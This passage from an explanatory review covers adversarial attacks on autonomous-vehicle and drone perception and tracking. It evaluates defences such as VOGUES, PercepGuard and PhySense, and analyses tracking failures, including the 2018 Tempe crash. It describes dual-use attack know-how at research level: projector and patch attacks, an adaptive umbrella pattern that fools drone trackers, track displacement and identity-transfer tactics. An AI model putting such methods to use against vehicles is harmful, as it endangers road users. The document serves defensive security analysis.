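The fourth stage is meant to catch adaptive attackers, who have to falsify the parts as well as the box. Falsified parts tend to form an unnatural figure, with missing joints or stretched limbs. The recurrent network predicts the next arrangement of parts from the previous ones, compares the prediction with the new frame and gives a score between 0 and 1. VOGUES raises an alarm if the score is below 0.5. The training data were 13,000 videos of human activities and 606 driving videos from BDD100K.

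### Detection rates and false alarms

For the digital tests, Muller and colleagues used 197 BDD100K videos for vehicles and 19,562 pictures of people from the MPII collection for pedestrians. They applied four attacks to each: moving a track by 200 pixels, removing all tracks, changing a class and deleting an object. VOGUES detected 100% of the attacks on vehicles and 99.49% of those on pedestrians.

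These rates were identical for all four attacks because VOGUES either detected all four on a sample or missed all four. Muller and colleagues conclude that attacks on the tracker don't affect the detection of parts. That supports the design, but it also means that the four results amount to one, which mostly measures how well the program finds parts in an ordinary picture. The displaced tracks were also easy cases, since a shift of 200 pixels moves most boxes well clear of the object. The paper gives no results for smaller shifts.

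In real-world tests, VOGUES detected 95 of 101 successful attacks, or 94%. It caught all 32 attacks on pedestrians and 63 of 69 on vehicles. The misses were similar, for example a mislabelled vehicle far away in darkness. The test vehicles never exceeded 20 mph (32 km/h), and the researchers avoided direct sunlight, which would have weakened the attacks. The pedestrian recordings came from a camera mounted high on a wall above a building entrance, so they are weak evidence of how well VOGUES works for pedestrians seen from a moving car.

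The paper's abstract reports an average detection rate of 96.78%. This is the midpoint between the digital and real-world results, so 101 recordings count as much as about 79,000 digital tests.

VOGUES raised a false alarm in 1.78% of 1,600 samples of normal driving footage. Each sample was probably a full 40-second BDD100K clip, which would mean about one false alarm every 38 minutes, far fewer than the roughly six per minute implied by PercepGuard's original results. If the samples were single frames, there would be about 11 false alarms a minute at ten frames a second. The false alarm rate on surveillance images was 2.98%. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which cannot be an average of the two because it is higher than both.

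About 8% of the false alarms came from the ordinary detector or tracker, for instance when it lost a blurred object whose parts VOGUES could still detect. The rest came from errors in finding parts, such as two sets for one object. Because the numbers of boxes and sets of parts must match exactly, one duplicate sets off an alarm. On sports pictures, VOGUES wrongly flagged 20.2% of 782 examples, often because the detector drew a single box around a blurred crowd in which VOGUES found several people. Muller and colleagues expect fewer such false alarms in cars, whose cameras usually have a fixed focus, though a dense group at a crossing might cause a similar mismatch without any blur.

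VOGUES processed 23 frames a second on a laptop with a modest graphics processor. Its stages took about 0.07 s per frame in total, which would allow only 14 frames a second if it processed them one at a time, so it probably works on several frames at once. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels a little over 1 m in 0.07 s.

VOGUES was no better than the older check, PercepGuard, at the task PercepGuard was designed for. When an attack changed stop signs into pedestrians, VOGUES detected 98.48% and PercepGuard 99%, although VOGUES had fewer false positives. Muller and colleagues recommend using VOGUES together with checks on object detection. They also suggest that a vehicle should drive more cautiously after a single alert and hand control to a person only after several in a row.

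### What "30 times stronger" means

Muller and colleagues write in their abstract that an adaptive attack on VOGUES has to change the image 30 times as strongly as earlier attacks on trackers did. But in the body of the paper, they describe adaptive attacks as 49.9% stronger than non-adaptive ones, which would be a far smaller increase.

The two figures may describe the same result. Adaptive attacks changed the average pixel by 127.27 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or 49.9% of 255, so the percentage appears to be a share of the full brightness range rather than an increase over earlier attacks. A factor of 30 would then mean that earlier attacks changed the average pixel by about four levels. Without the recurrent network, the percentage was 21.9%, so the fourth stage more than doubled the change an attacker needed.

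A change of 127 levels is very easy to see. Muller and colleagues cite a study in which almost 98% of participants clearly saw similar changes once the largest exceeded 32 levels. They argue that a driver could take over, or a passer-by could call the authorities. However, a robotaxi won't stop for a strange-looking scene unless its software reacts to it.

The factor of 30 comes from one method of searching for small changes. A better method might find smaller ones, so the factor is not a minimum for every attack. With no limit on the changes, adaptive attacks on VOGUES succeeded every time.

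Physical limits helped more: in 40 simulated driving scenes, the attackers' success rate fell to 85% when the group allowed changes of any strength but only on surfaces that a projector could reach. In real-world tests, where the equipment also limited the strength of the changes, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that had fooled the tracker. The group estimated that a strong enough projector would cost about $13,000 in dim light and $375,000 in daylight. These results are good evidence that VOGUES works against attackers with weak projectors, but the cost estimates do not apply to printed patterns.

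### Both checks on drone footage

*FlyTrap*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, tested the two checks against a printed pattern meant to fool camera-guided drones that follow a person. These drones stay at a constant distance by keeping the person's box the same size in the image. The person being followed held an umbrella with the pattern on it, which made the tracking software report too small a box so that the drone would move closer.

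The attacker had full knowledge of the tracking network. In the adaptive condition, the researchers also designed the pattern to satisfy the check under test. They ran the checks on recorded videos of people and places that the attacker had already filmed, which favoured the attacker. The table gives the share of cases in which each check raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking networks.

| Footage | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
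|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard flagged 2.8% of adaptive attacks, a lower rate than the 5% of normal tracks it wrongly flagged in its designers' driving tests. Its 0.7% false alarm rate on normal drone footage is a fairer comparison, since the camera and scenes were the same. Adaptive attacks set off more alarms than normal tracking did on the drone, but PercepGuard still missed about 97% of them.

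PercepGuard was poorly suited to this task. The attack falsified the size of the object's box but not its class, and a small box can still have a person's shape and move like a person. The result therefore confirms the weakness against false tracks that Muller and colleagues had already found. It does not measure how well PercepGuard would detect a car labelled as a person, which is the task it was designed for.

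VOGUES still flagged about half of the adaptive attacks, with rates from 32.4% to 77.9% depending on the tracking network, compared with 3.7% for normal tracking. But it flagged ordinary umbrellas even more often, so if someone with an umbrella set off an alarm, the operator could not tell whether an attack was under way. A limit loose enough to accept most ordinary umbrellas would probably let many of the adaptive attacks through too. The umbrella result also matters for cars, which often encounter umbrellas in the rain.

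The Irvine group trained its own recurrent network for VOGUES on the human-activity videos because VOGUES's designers had not released theirs. The group also adapted the check to a single tracked person. As the study describes it, the spatial test compared the tracker's box with an object detector's box, whereas the original compares the tracker's box with a box around the object's parts. These changes make the 52.4% weaker evidence about VOGUES than the 2.8% is about PercepGuard, whose released network the group used.

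Having to satisfy the checks did little to reduce the attacks' success. The study scores an attack by how often it shrinks the box enough, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of success. The average score across the four networks was 53.6% for attacks that ignored the checks, about 57% for those designed to satisfy PercepGuard and 48% for those designed to satisfy VOGUES. If attacking had become much harder, as the factor of 30 suggests, the score should have dropped much more, although the two studies measured difficulty differently.

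The group also tested VisionGuard, which looks for unexpected changes in the vehicle's own movement. In a drone simulator, the attack set off no alarm at any threshold tried, even at thresholds where normal tracking set off false alarms. The test used only one attack sequence of about 130 frames.

In real flights, a patterned umbrella drew three models of consumer drone closer. One model crashed in six of its ten flights and another in eight of ten. These flights show that the basic attack works outside recorded video. The group did not test the adaptive patterns on commercial drones, so the flights provide no evidence about evading the checks.

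### How far the drone results apply to cars

The tracking software in the two studies is fairly similar. Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES with DaSiamRPN, a tracker from the same family as three of the four in the drone study. Many driving systems, however, build tracks from a detector's boxes and follow dozens of objects at once. Zhang and colleagues find that attacks that target a car's tracking and prediction through its detector need high precision and continuity.

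The attacker in the drone study also had an unusually favourable position, because the drone was following them and they could keep the pattern pointed at the camera and hide behind it. A car passes people and parked vehicles at changing angles, and the object an attacker wants to falsify may belong to somebody else. An attacker who puts a pattern on their own vehicle and drives ahead of the target is in a position closer to the one in the drone study.

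The drones also judged distance from the size of the box, so a false size produced a false distance, whereas a car with LiDAR or radar measures distance separately. The drone study tested PercepGuard with the boxes alone, not the version that adds speed data. Man and colleagues argue that such context makes adaptive attacks much harder, but the study did not test that claim.

Some evidence comes from driving systems themselves. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern made an object's 3D box shift coherently from frame to frame. The error passed through the later stages of a driving system and caused unnecessary braking. The experiments used existing recordings and simulation. In the paper's assessment, temporal and physical consistency checks reduce this weakness but do not remove it. This agrees with the drone study's broader finding that a false output can be consistent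 over time.

### The claim of a universal defence

Muller, Wang and colleagues, who designed PercepGuard and VOGUES, are more optimistic. *Spatiotemporal Consistency*, their 2025 article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, is subtitled "a universal defense against attacks on autonomous systems".

This claim builds on reasoning in their earlier papers. Many defences look for a particular kind of interference, such as a patch, and may fail when an attacker switches to another kind. Man and colleagues designed PercepGuard to examine the falsified output instead, so that it would work whether the cause was a sticker, a screen or a projector. VOGUES applies the same reasoning to tracks, since a box should match the parts of the object inside it however the attacker moved the box.

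To evade detection, an attacker who adapts to the checks has to produce an output that serves their purpose and also passes several tests over many frames. Muller and colleagues chose networks for VOGUES that rely on different features from those used by the detector and tracker, so that fooling one would not automatically fool the others. They cite a theorem from earlier work that extra models make the whole system more robust if those models are right often enough on both normal and attacked images.

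The tests with screens, projectors and digital changes support the first half of the argument well. They show that one consistency check can detect several kinds of attack without prior information about how they work. The drone study mainly challenges the second half, since its attacker produced one pattern that fooled the tracker and, in many cases, also passed the check. Using several different networks adds less protection than expected if they all examine the same image and the attacker controls the relevant part of it.

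It is therefore reasonable to call the principle "universal", since it applies to many attack methods and kinds of data, but the word is too strong for either existing check. PercepGuard misses believable false tracks, VOGUES does not cover ghosts, and the VOGUES paper acknowledges that an attacker with no limit on image changes can always evade its check.

VOGUES's lead author, Raymond Muller, has since pointed to another limit. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* describes DetStorm, an attack studied by Muller's group that overwhelms a vehicle's perception with large numbers of false objects. "If an attacker can delay perception, they can also delay defenses," Muller says in the article. Such a delay could affect VOGUES directly, because it has to find and match the parts of every object in view. The article calls for defences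 that do not rely solely on perception data.

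## When the tracker prolongs a short detection error

A tracker's memory usually keeps a vehicle from reacting to brief false detections and brief missed ones, but it can also preserve an error after the detector has recovered. If a false detection becomes part of a track's history, the vehicle may react for a second or more to an error that lasted only a tenth of a second.

### How an error outlasts its cause

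Much of the lasting damage comes from the track's velocity. Suppose a car is parked beside the lane and, in one frame, the detector places its box 0.5 m too close to the lane. An error this small is within the limit in the earlier worked example. With the same weight of 0.36, the tracker moves the car's estimated position by 0.18 m. It also changes the estimated velocity, because an object that seems to have shifted may have started to move:

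change in velocity = k × residual / time between frames

The constant k depends on how the designers set up the filter. If k is 0.1 and frames are 0.1 s apart, the change is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.1, or 0.5 m/s. Correct measurements would soon reverse it. But if a passing van hides the parked car for the next second, the tracker must rely on its prediction alone, and the estimated position moves another 0.5 m towards the lane.

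If the car comes back into view too far from its predicted position for a match, the tracker keeps the old track for a while and starts a new one for the real car. Until the new track has enough matches, the list omits the real car but still includes the old track, where there is no car. A temporal check that compares measurements with the old track could even flag the correct measurement as suspicious.

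If the old track has already ended, the tracker has to estimate the returning object's speed from scratch, and the planner may not receive the object until the tracker has confirmed it again.

### Displaced tracks

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) provided early evidence that someone could cause such errors deliberately. The researchers used 20 clips of real driving, recorded at 30 frames a second. The target was a parked car in ten clips and a moving car in the other ten. They digitally falsified the target's detections and passed them to a tracker that combined a Kalman filter with overlap matching. An attempt succeeded if the real car no longer matched any existing track once the detector reported it correctly again.

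On average, this took two or three consecutive frames, or at most a tenth of a second. With three falsified frames, nearly every attempt succeeded. With one, the success rate was 50% or 30%, depending on how much measurement noise the filter was set to expect. Removing the car from the detector's output for a similar time succeeded in at most 25% of attempts, because the tracker usually kept predicting the car's position.

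The after-effects depend on the tracker's settings. Jia and colleagues used settings recommended in earlier work, which keep a lost track for 60 frames and confirm a new one after six. Three bad frames could therefore leave a displaced track in the tracker's list for up to 2 s and keep the real car off the list for 0.2 s. At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers 33 m in 2 s and 3 m in 0.2 s. Jia and colleagues warn that a parked car that seems to pull out could cause an emergency stop, and that a car ahead that seems to leave the lane could cause a crash. Their tests measured only the tracker's output, not braking or steering.

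Deleting lost tracks sooner limits the after-effects but does not prevent the displacement. The group also tried a tracker that kept lost tracks for only five frames and confirmed new ones after two. Displacing a track still took two or three frames on average, although the false track would have lasted only about 0.17 s. However, hiding the car for five frames now deleted its track, compared with 60 frames before.

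Jia and colleagues calculated that hiding an object for 60 frames would require a success rate of over 98% per frame, and no attack they knew of came close. Sato and colleagues have since hidden a car from a LiDAR detector with 98% success for 15 s, so LiDAR attacks now do come close. Simply hiding an object is therefore a more serious threat to long-memory trackers than it seemed in 2019.

The 2019 results also come from one tracker design and from clips the group picked by hand from a random sample of 100. No test involved a physical object. *ControlLoc* (2024) later reported displacing tracks in the physical world. VOGUES can detect large displacements, but a displacement that begins with a small error may be harder to spot.

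### Identity transfer between two people

A track can go wrong even when every detection is correct. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, studied cases in which one pedestrian deliberately makes the tracker assign their identity to another pedestrian. Checks for ghosts, dropped objects or wrong classes miss this attack, because both people are real and the detector gives each the right class and position. The attack is dangerous because the prediction step extends each person's path from the other's past. It might expect a pedestrian who is walking towards the vehicle to continue along the pavement.

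The group tested six camera-based trackers. The attacker had full knowledge of one of them, SORT, the tracker from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. The group then tried the same movements on the other five. It ran 100 simulations in Carla for each type of scene. For the real footage, the group mounted a camera on the front of a car in an empty car park and filmed people performing simpler movements without computer guidance.

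The table covers the two driving scenes, with similar-looking pedestrians. They cross in front of a stopped vehicle in one scene and walk parallel to a moving vehicle in the other. Each cell gives the attack's success rate in per cent, followed by the rate at which the tracker confused identities without an attack.

| Tracker | Simulation, crossing | Simulation, parallel | Real footage, crossing | Real footage, parallel |
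|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100 / 15 | 100 / 6 | 37.5 / 16 | 30 / 15 |
| ByteTrack | 45 / 16 | 66 / 5 | 37.5 / 16 | 20 / 10 |
| OC-SORT | 69 / 15 | 69 / 3 | 35 / 10 | 40 / 5 |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74 / 15 | 80 / 4 | 30 / 12 | 45 / 20 |
| BoT-SORT | 78 / 12 | 79 / 10 | 37.5 / 10 | 20 / 5 |
| StrongSORT | 77 / 6 | 85 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 |

In a third simulated scene, viewed from a raised surveillance camera, the attack succeeded in every run against SORT and in 74% to 93% of runs against the other trackers.

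Deep OC-SORT's 45% in real footage is the highest rate for an attack on the road, but the tracker also confused identities in 20% of encounters without an attack. A check that raised an alarm at every identity swap would therefore produce many false alarms when people cross paths.

The criterion for success was also looser on real footage, where a transfer in one direction was enough, than in the simulations, which required a lasting exchange. Even so, the attack succeeded much less often on real footage. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to people moving less precisely and partly to the simulator, which supplied perfect bounding boxes even when one person hid the other.

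Comparing appearance helped some trackers. When the two people wore clearly different clothes, the attack never succeeded against StrongSORT in real footage, and its success rate against BoT-SORT fell to 17.5% in the crossing scene and zero in the parallel one. But it still succeeded in 20% to 32.5% of attempts against Deep OC-SORT, which also compares appearance. The tracker from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, which relies mainly on appearance to choose between plausible matches, did worst. Even with different clothes and no attack, it transferred identities in 22.5% to 30% of encounters. Relying on appearance is a problem when people overlap, because one person's box then contains part of the other.

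Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth from LiDAR or several cameras, which would separate people who overlap in the image. Designers could also tune the motion model to expect abrupt movements, but the group warns that this may cause more identity errors in normal traffic. The study did not measure how a transfer affects path prediction or driving, so its success rates describe tracking errors and not dangerous events.

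### Braking late for a car that returns

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) traced how detection errors affect braking in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a simulation study from Astana IT University. They tested two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping a safe following distance. Both received tracked objects from a simulated LiDAR system. No collisions occurred in 720 runs without interference.

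The group then altered the detections directly. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 s in motorway traffic, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared. The emergency braking system treated it as a new object and restarted its estimate of the danger, so braking began 0.6 s late on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 17 m in that time. The shortest time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if neither vehicle changed speed, fell from 1.9 s to 0.7 s.

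In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but near misses increased. The gap fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without interference. When detections switched on and off from frame to frame, the vehicle alternately braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs, even though the individual errors were often small.

These percentages apply to the durations and traffic that Ganiuly and colleagues chose, so they do not measure the risk on a real road. The group also does not state how long its tracker kept a lost object. A tracker that predicted the missing vehicle's position for one second might have kept tracking it through a 0.4 s gap. It is hard to explain why emergency braking, which was set to start at a time to collision of 1.2 s, occurred in 6.1% of normal runs when the shortest time recorded was 1.6 s. The mechanism is more convincing than the exact rates. A fatal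 crash in 2018 shows that a loss of history can matter outside simulation.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No attacker was involved, and the system reported no sensor failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded.

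The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But when an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. It also predicted that anything in the class "other" would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
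| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

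The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds as she walked steadily across the road, but the system discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her label. Whenever the label stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. It first predicted a collision 1.2 s before impact.

By then, based on the recorded speeds, the vehicle was just over 20 m from the point of impact and needed about 40 m to stop within the system's own braking limits. A correct prediction at 2.5 s would have left a little under 50 m, when the vehicle needed about 42 m to stop.

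The system did not brake even at 1.2 s. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because the company was worried about false alarms. During that second, either the software was supposed to verify the danger or the operator was supposed to take over. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

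The lost history was one of several causes. The NTSB also found that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 s before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. That version also had better classification and allowed for people crossing anywhere, so the simulation does not show how much the preserved history contributed.

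### How far tracking amplifies an attack

A deliberate attack could cause the same kind of loss. In a small test on nuScenes data, included in their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's class to "motorcycle". The tracker, from Weng and colleagues, handled the two classes separately, so it started a new track. After 0.5 s, it discarded the car's original track and its history. The new track was still too short for the prediction software to use, so the real car had no predicted path. This was a single demonstration with one set of software, but Apollo and Autoware also take class into account in tracking.

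Zhang and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that tracking and prediction can amplify detection errors, which helps an attacker who cannot falsify nearby objects directly, but that this requires precise and sustained interference. One earlier study of path prediction found that keeping up an error for six frames was much harder than causing it once.

Jia and colleagues needed only two or three frames, but their attack had to work in every one of them and put the false detection in a suitable place, which is far easier in a recording than on a road. Complete driving systems may also suppress some errors that spread in research software. Apollo, for instance, smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly.

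### Quick or slow confirmation and deletion

Designers cannot remove these problems by simply making the tracker's memory longer or shorter. The effects of each choice pull in opposite directions:

| Choice | Helps with | Makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm quickly | Pedestrians who step into view, cars that reappear | Brief ghosts |
| Confirm slowly | Brief ghosts | Delay before braking for a real object |
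| Delete quickly | Displaced tracks, objects that have left | Short disappearances of real objects |
| Delete slowly | Short disappearances of real objects | Displaced tracks, objects that have left |

Published tracker settings differ widely. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Night-time Highway Perception* (2026) describes a tracker that confirms an object after at least 0.5 s and five matches, and deletes a confirmed track after 0.5 s without a match. The next table compares it with two trackers already described and gives the distance a vehicle covers at 60 km/h.

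| Tracker | Keeps a lost track for | Confirms a new one after |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, best settings | 0.2 s (3 m) | 0.3 s (5 m) |
| Night-time motorway tracker | 0.5 s (8 m) | 0.5 s (8 m) |
| Jia and colleagues, recommended settings | 2 s (33 m) | 0.2 s (3 m) |

A 0.4 s disappearance would end a track under the first settings but not under the other two. But a displaced track could last ten times as long under the third settings as under the first.

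Research on ordinary tracking accuracy favours keeping tracks for longer after detections stop. *SimpleTrack* (2021) found that on Waymo's recordings, trackers assigned new identities mainly because they had ended tracks too early, not because they had matched the wrong objects. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used prediction to maintain the tracks of hidden objects and avoided 96% of the vehicle identity changes that early deletion causes. Neither result involved an attacker. A tracker that never deletes a hidden car's track might also preserve a displaced track for much longer, unless the vehicle gives less weight to objects that no sensor has recently detected.

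A tracker can also preserve a returning object's history by matching it to its old track, but here too, deciding quickly leads to more errors. In *ReWorld-Track* (2026), which tested vehicles that passed between several cameras, removing the method's option to wait cut the average time to accept a returning vehicle from 1.03 s to 0.61 s but raised the share of false matches from 4.90% to 12.74%. Each false match gives an object the history of a different one. The cameras were not on board a vehicle, so the times may not carry over to on-board tracking.

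New tracks are also the least accurate. In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a stopped car came into view when the ego vehicle moved out to overtake another. The tracker picked it up immediately, early enough to change the overtaking path, but the lateral position error was largest at that moment, at 0.83 m. A strict limit on the first few residuals could therefore reject a real car when the vehicle most needs to react to it.

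Some trackers vary their rules for confirming and deleting objects. The night-time tracker deletes unconfirmed objects after only 0.2 s, so brief false detections disappear sooner than established cars. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends adjusting both the confirmation and deletion thresholds when bad weather or a fault affects a sensor.

The vehicle can also respond to uncertainty before the tracker resolves it. Ganiuly and colleagues tested this alongside a stricter confirmation rule. Ghosts had triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and most of these lasted less than 0.3 s. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. This rule would not prevent braking for ghosts that last longer, and it delays braking for real obstacles.

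To handle vanishing vehicles, the group had the ego vehicle slow down whenever detections became unstable. This reduced collisions in motorway traffic from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and increased travel time by 6.8%. An attacker could still use such a rule to slow traffic, but slowing moderately is much less dangerous than making an emergency stop or stopping too late.

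## Checks that use several sensors or other vehicles

Rules for confirming and deleting tracks control how quickly a detection affects driving. They do not test whether the detection is real, but a second source of evidence can. Suppose a LiDAR reports a car 15 m ahead. If the car is 1.5 m tall and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the car should be 1,000 × 1.5 / 15 = 100 pixels tall in the matching part of the image. If the gap closes at 5 m/s, the car should be 150 pixels tall a second later. An attacker who only injects laser points does not change the image. To pass the check, the fake car has to appear in the right place at the right time in both sensors' data.

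A disagreement does not show which source is wrong, and sensors also disagree when none is under attack. If a LiDAR and a camera each miss 5% of real objects and their misses are unrelated, a vehicle that accepts only objects detected by both will miss 9.75%. Accepting objects detected by either sensor reduces this to 0.25%, but a false object in one sensor is then enough to make the vehicle brake.

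The sources must also be hard to falsify together. PercepGuard, for example, detected far fewer attacks when the attacker controlled the speed sensor and LiDAR as well as the camera.

### PhySense: several clues from one camera

PhySense uses independent evidence from a single camera's images. It estimates each object's class from its size, texture, behaviour and relations to other objects, then compares the result with the class the detector assigned.

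A network estimates a 3D box for each object from the image. For the size clue, PhySense compares the box with labelled objects. If 900 of 1,000 labelled objects about 0.6 m wide are pedestrians, an object of that width has a 90% probability of being a pedestrian on this clue alone. For texture, PhySense samples eight small regions of the object and classifies their patterns of light and dark. A sticker that covers part of a car may leave some of these regions uncovered.

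The behaviour clue comes from a recurrent network that Yu and colleagues trained on 13,857 labelled examples, such as a vehicle turning left. Its inputs include speed and acceleration, which PhySense calculates from the centre *c* of the 3D box in the last three frames, with *f* frames a second:

acceleration = f² × [c(t) − 2 × c(t − 1) + c(t − 2)]

This calculation magnifies errors. At ten frames a second, a 10 cm error in the latest position changes the calculated acceleration by 10 m/s², about as much as a car's hardest braking. PhySense therefore also applies simple physical rules that set the probability of impossible behaviours to zero. It ignores vertical movement, which is usually small compared with the measurement noise.

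The last clue is how objects interact. Even if the detector mislabels a car, the driver behind it still matches its speed and keeps a distance. PhySense looks for pairs of objects that are close together or whose paths will soon cross, and uses rules to recognise 25 kinds of interaction, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

To combine the clues, PhySense uses a conditional random field. This is a graph in which each object is a node and each relation is a link, with a score for every possible assignment of classes. In simplified form, the score is:

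score = Σ(objects) [p_size + p_texture + w₁ × p_behaviour] + Σ(linked pairs) w₂

Each *p* is the probability of the assigned class based on one clue. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the classes, and PhySense learns them from examples. PhySense chooses the assignment with the highest total, so a confident classification of one object can help classify its neighbours.

Suppose a patch makes the detector label a car as a pedestrian. For the class "car", the clues might contribute 0.9 for size, 0.6 for texture, 0.8 for behaviour and 0.5 for relations, a total of 2.8. For "pedestrian", they might contribute 0.02, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 0.52. PhySense would choose "car" and raise an alarm. If the attacker falsified the texture completely, the totals would be 2.2 and 1.22, and PhySense would still choose "car".

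PhySense also links each object to the same object in earlier frames. If PhySense and the detector previously assigned the object the same class, and the detector's class has not changed, PhySense keeps that class without recalculating it. This saves time and helps with objects that PhySense occasionally misclassifies.

### How well PhySense worked

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on recordings from nuScenes and KITTI and on simulated drives. They kept only objects that the detector had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table gives the results for large patches, and the results for small patches were similar.

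| Data | Mislabelled objects | Attacks detected | Correct class restored | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15,810 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| KITTI | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Simulation | 13,089 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% |

The group summarises these results as over 99% detection and about 98% correction. Detection is easier than correction because an attack counts as detected whenever PhySense assigns a different class from the detector's, even if that class is also wrong. Two defences that instead try to clean the image restored the right class for only 11.4% and 25.3% of objects. When the group removed the relations between objects from PhySense, correction fell to 88.6%.

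The paper's false negative rate of 5.4% does not match its other figures. It defines a false negative as an object that both the detector and PhySense put in a wrong class. If PhySense corrects 98.3% of mislabelled objects on nuScenes, only 1.7% of them should be false negatives. An average that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones could explain the difference.

PhySense's false positive rate on nuScenes and in simulation is about the same as PercepGuard's original rate, so it would also cause about six false alarms a minute. However, most of PhySense's errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which a vehicle would treat much alike. Ignoring this confusion would probably mean far fewer false alarms, although the group did not test this.

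PhySense ran several of its stages at once and took 0.037 s per input on average. The stages would have taken about 0.07 s one after another, half of it for texture. In a simulated drive, PhySense's delay shifted the vehicle's path by less than 3 cm on average in each direction.

The group also ran 8.6 hours of driving tests with a Tesla Model 3 in places such as car parks, residential streets and main roads. It altered the appearance of two target vehicles with printed patches, screens and a projector, then ran its own detector and PhySense on the Tesla's camera recordings. The tests did not involve Tesla's driving software. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because passing objects sometimes hid the target. Screens and projectors often failed to fool the detector in daylight, so the group tested those attacks in garages and on roads in the evening.

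Three kinds of adaptive attacker tried to fool both the detector and PhySense. The first targeted the texture and behaviour clues, and 12% of its patterns evaded PhySense on at least one sequence. The second worked from PhySense's final output, and 7% of its patterns did so. The third tried to exploit the classes carried over from earlier frames and always failed. Many patterns fooled both systems at some point but did not make both output the same wrong class for long.

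These rates are low, but they depend on how hard the attackers searched. PhySense contains steps that rule out the most efficient search methods, and the group used a slower one. The paper acknowledges that an attacker with enough time and computing power could still succeed.

PhySense's clues are also less independent than data from separate sensors, since an attack on the camera could distort several of them together. In a small trial, the group made the evidence more independent by combining the camera's images with 3D boxes from Apollo's LiDAR detector. Accuracy was only 85.6%, mainly because the LiDAR detector missed some objects even without an attack.

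### Finding an object after its box disappears

PhySense needs a box from the detector to classify an object, but a related approach, *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), can detect that a box has disappeared. It checks for false sensor data in real time by comparing evidence across space and time. Three of its designers, Xu, Deng and Zhang, later extended the idea from cars to other robots in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, which also gives the mathematics.

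Visual odometry estimates a vehicle's own movement by following distinctive points, such as the corners of windows, from one camera image to the next. The check uses the same calculation to find contradictions. It estimates the points' 3D positions from several images, moves them according to the vehicle's reported motion and predicts where they should appear next. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at this horizontal position in the image:

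u = f_x × X / Z + c_x

Here f_x is the focal length in pixels and c_x is the horizontal coordinate of the image's centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 1 m to the side and 20 m ahead appears 50 pixels from the centre. If the vehicle moves forward 1 m, the point should shift to 52.6 pixels. If a falsified motion reading gives 3 m instead, the predicted position is 58.8 pixels, about 6 pixels from the real point. Large errors across many points suggest that the reported motion is false.

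To detect a dropped object, the check predicts where the object's box should be in the new frame, allowing for the object's own movement, and compares the points inside with the prediction. If the points match but the detector no longer reports the object, it is probably still there, and the check raises an alarm. If the points match but the class has changed, the check reports a misclassification.

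Xu and colleagues tested the check with Apollo and the Carla simulator. The simulated attacker had access to the vehicle's internal messages and falsified the vehicle's reported position, its motion or its list of obstacles. Without fog, the check detected 99.5% of attacks across all categories. On average, it took 64 ms to detect a hidden obstacle and 66 ms to detect a wrong class. An earlier defence, DetectorGuard, detected 74% of hidden obstacles and took 119 ms.

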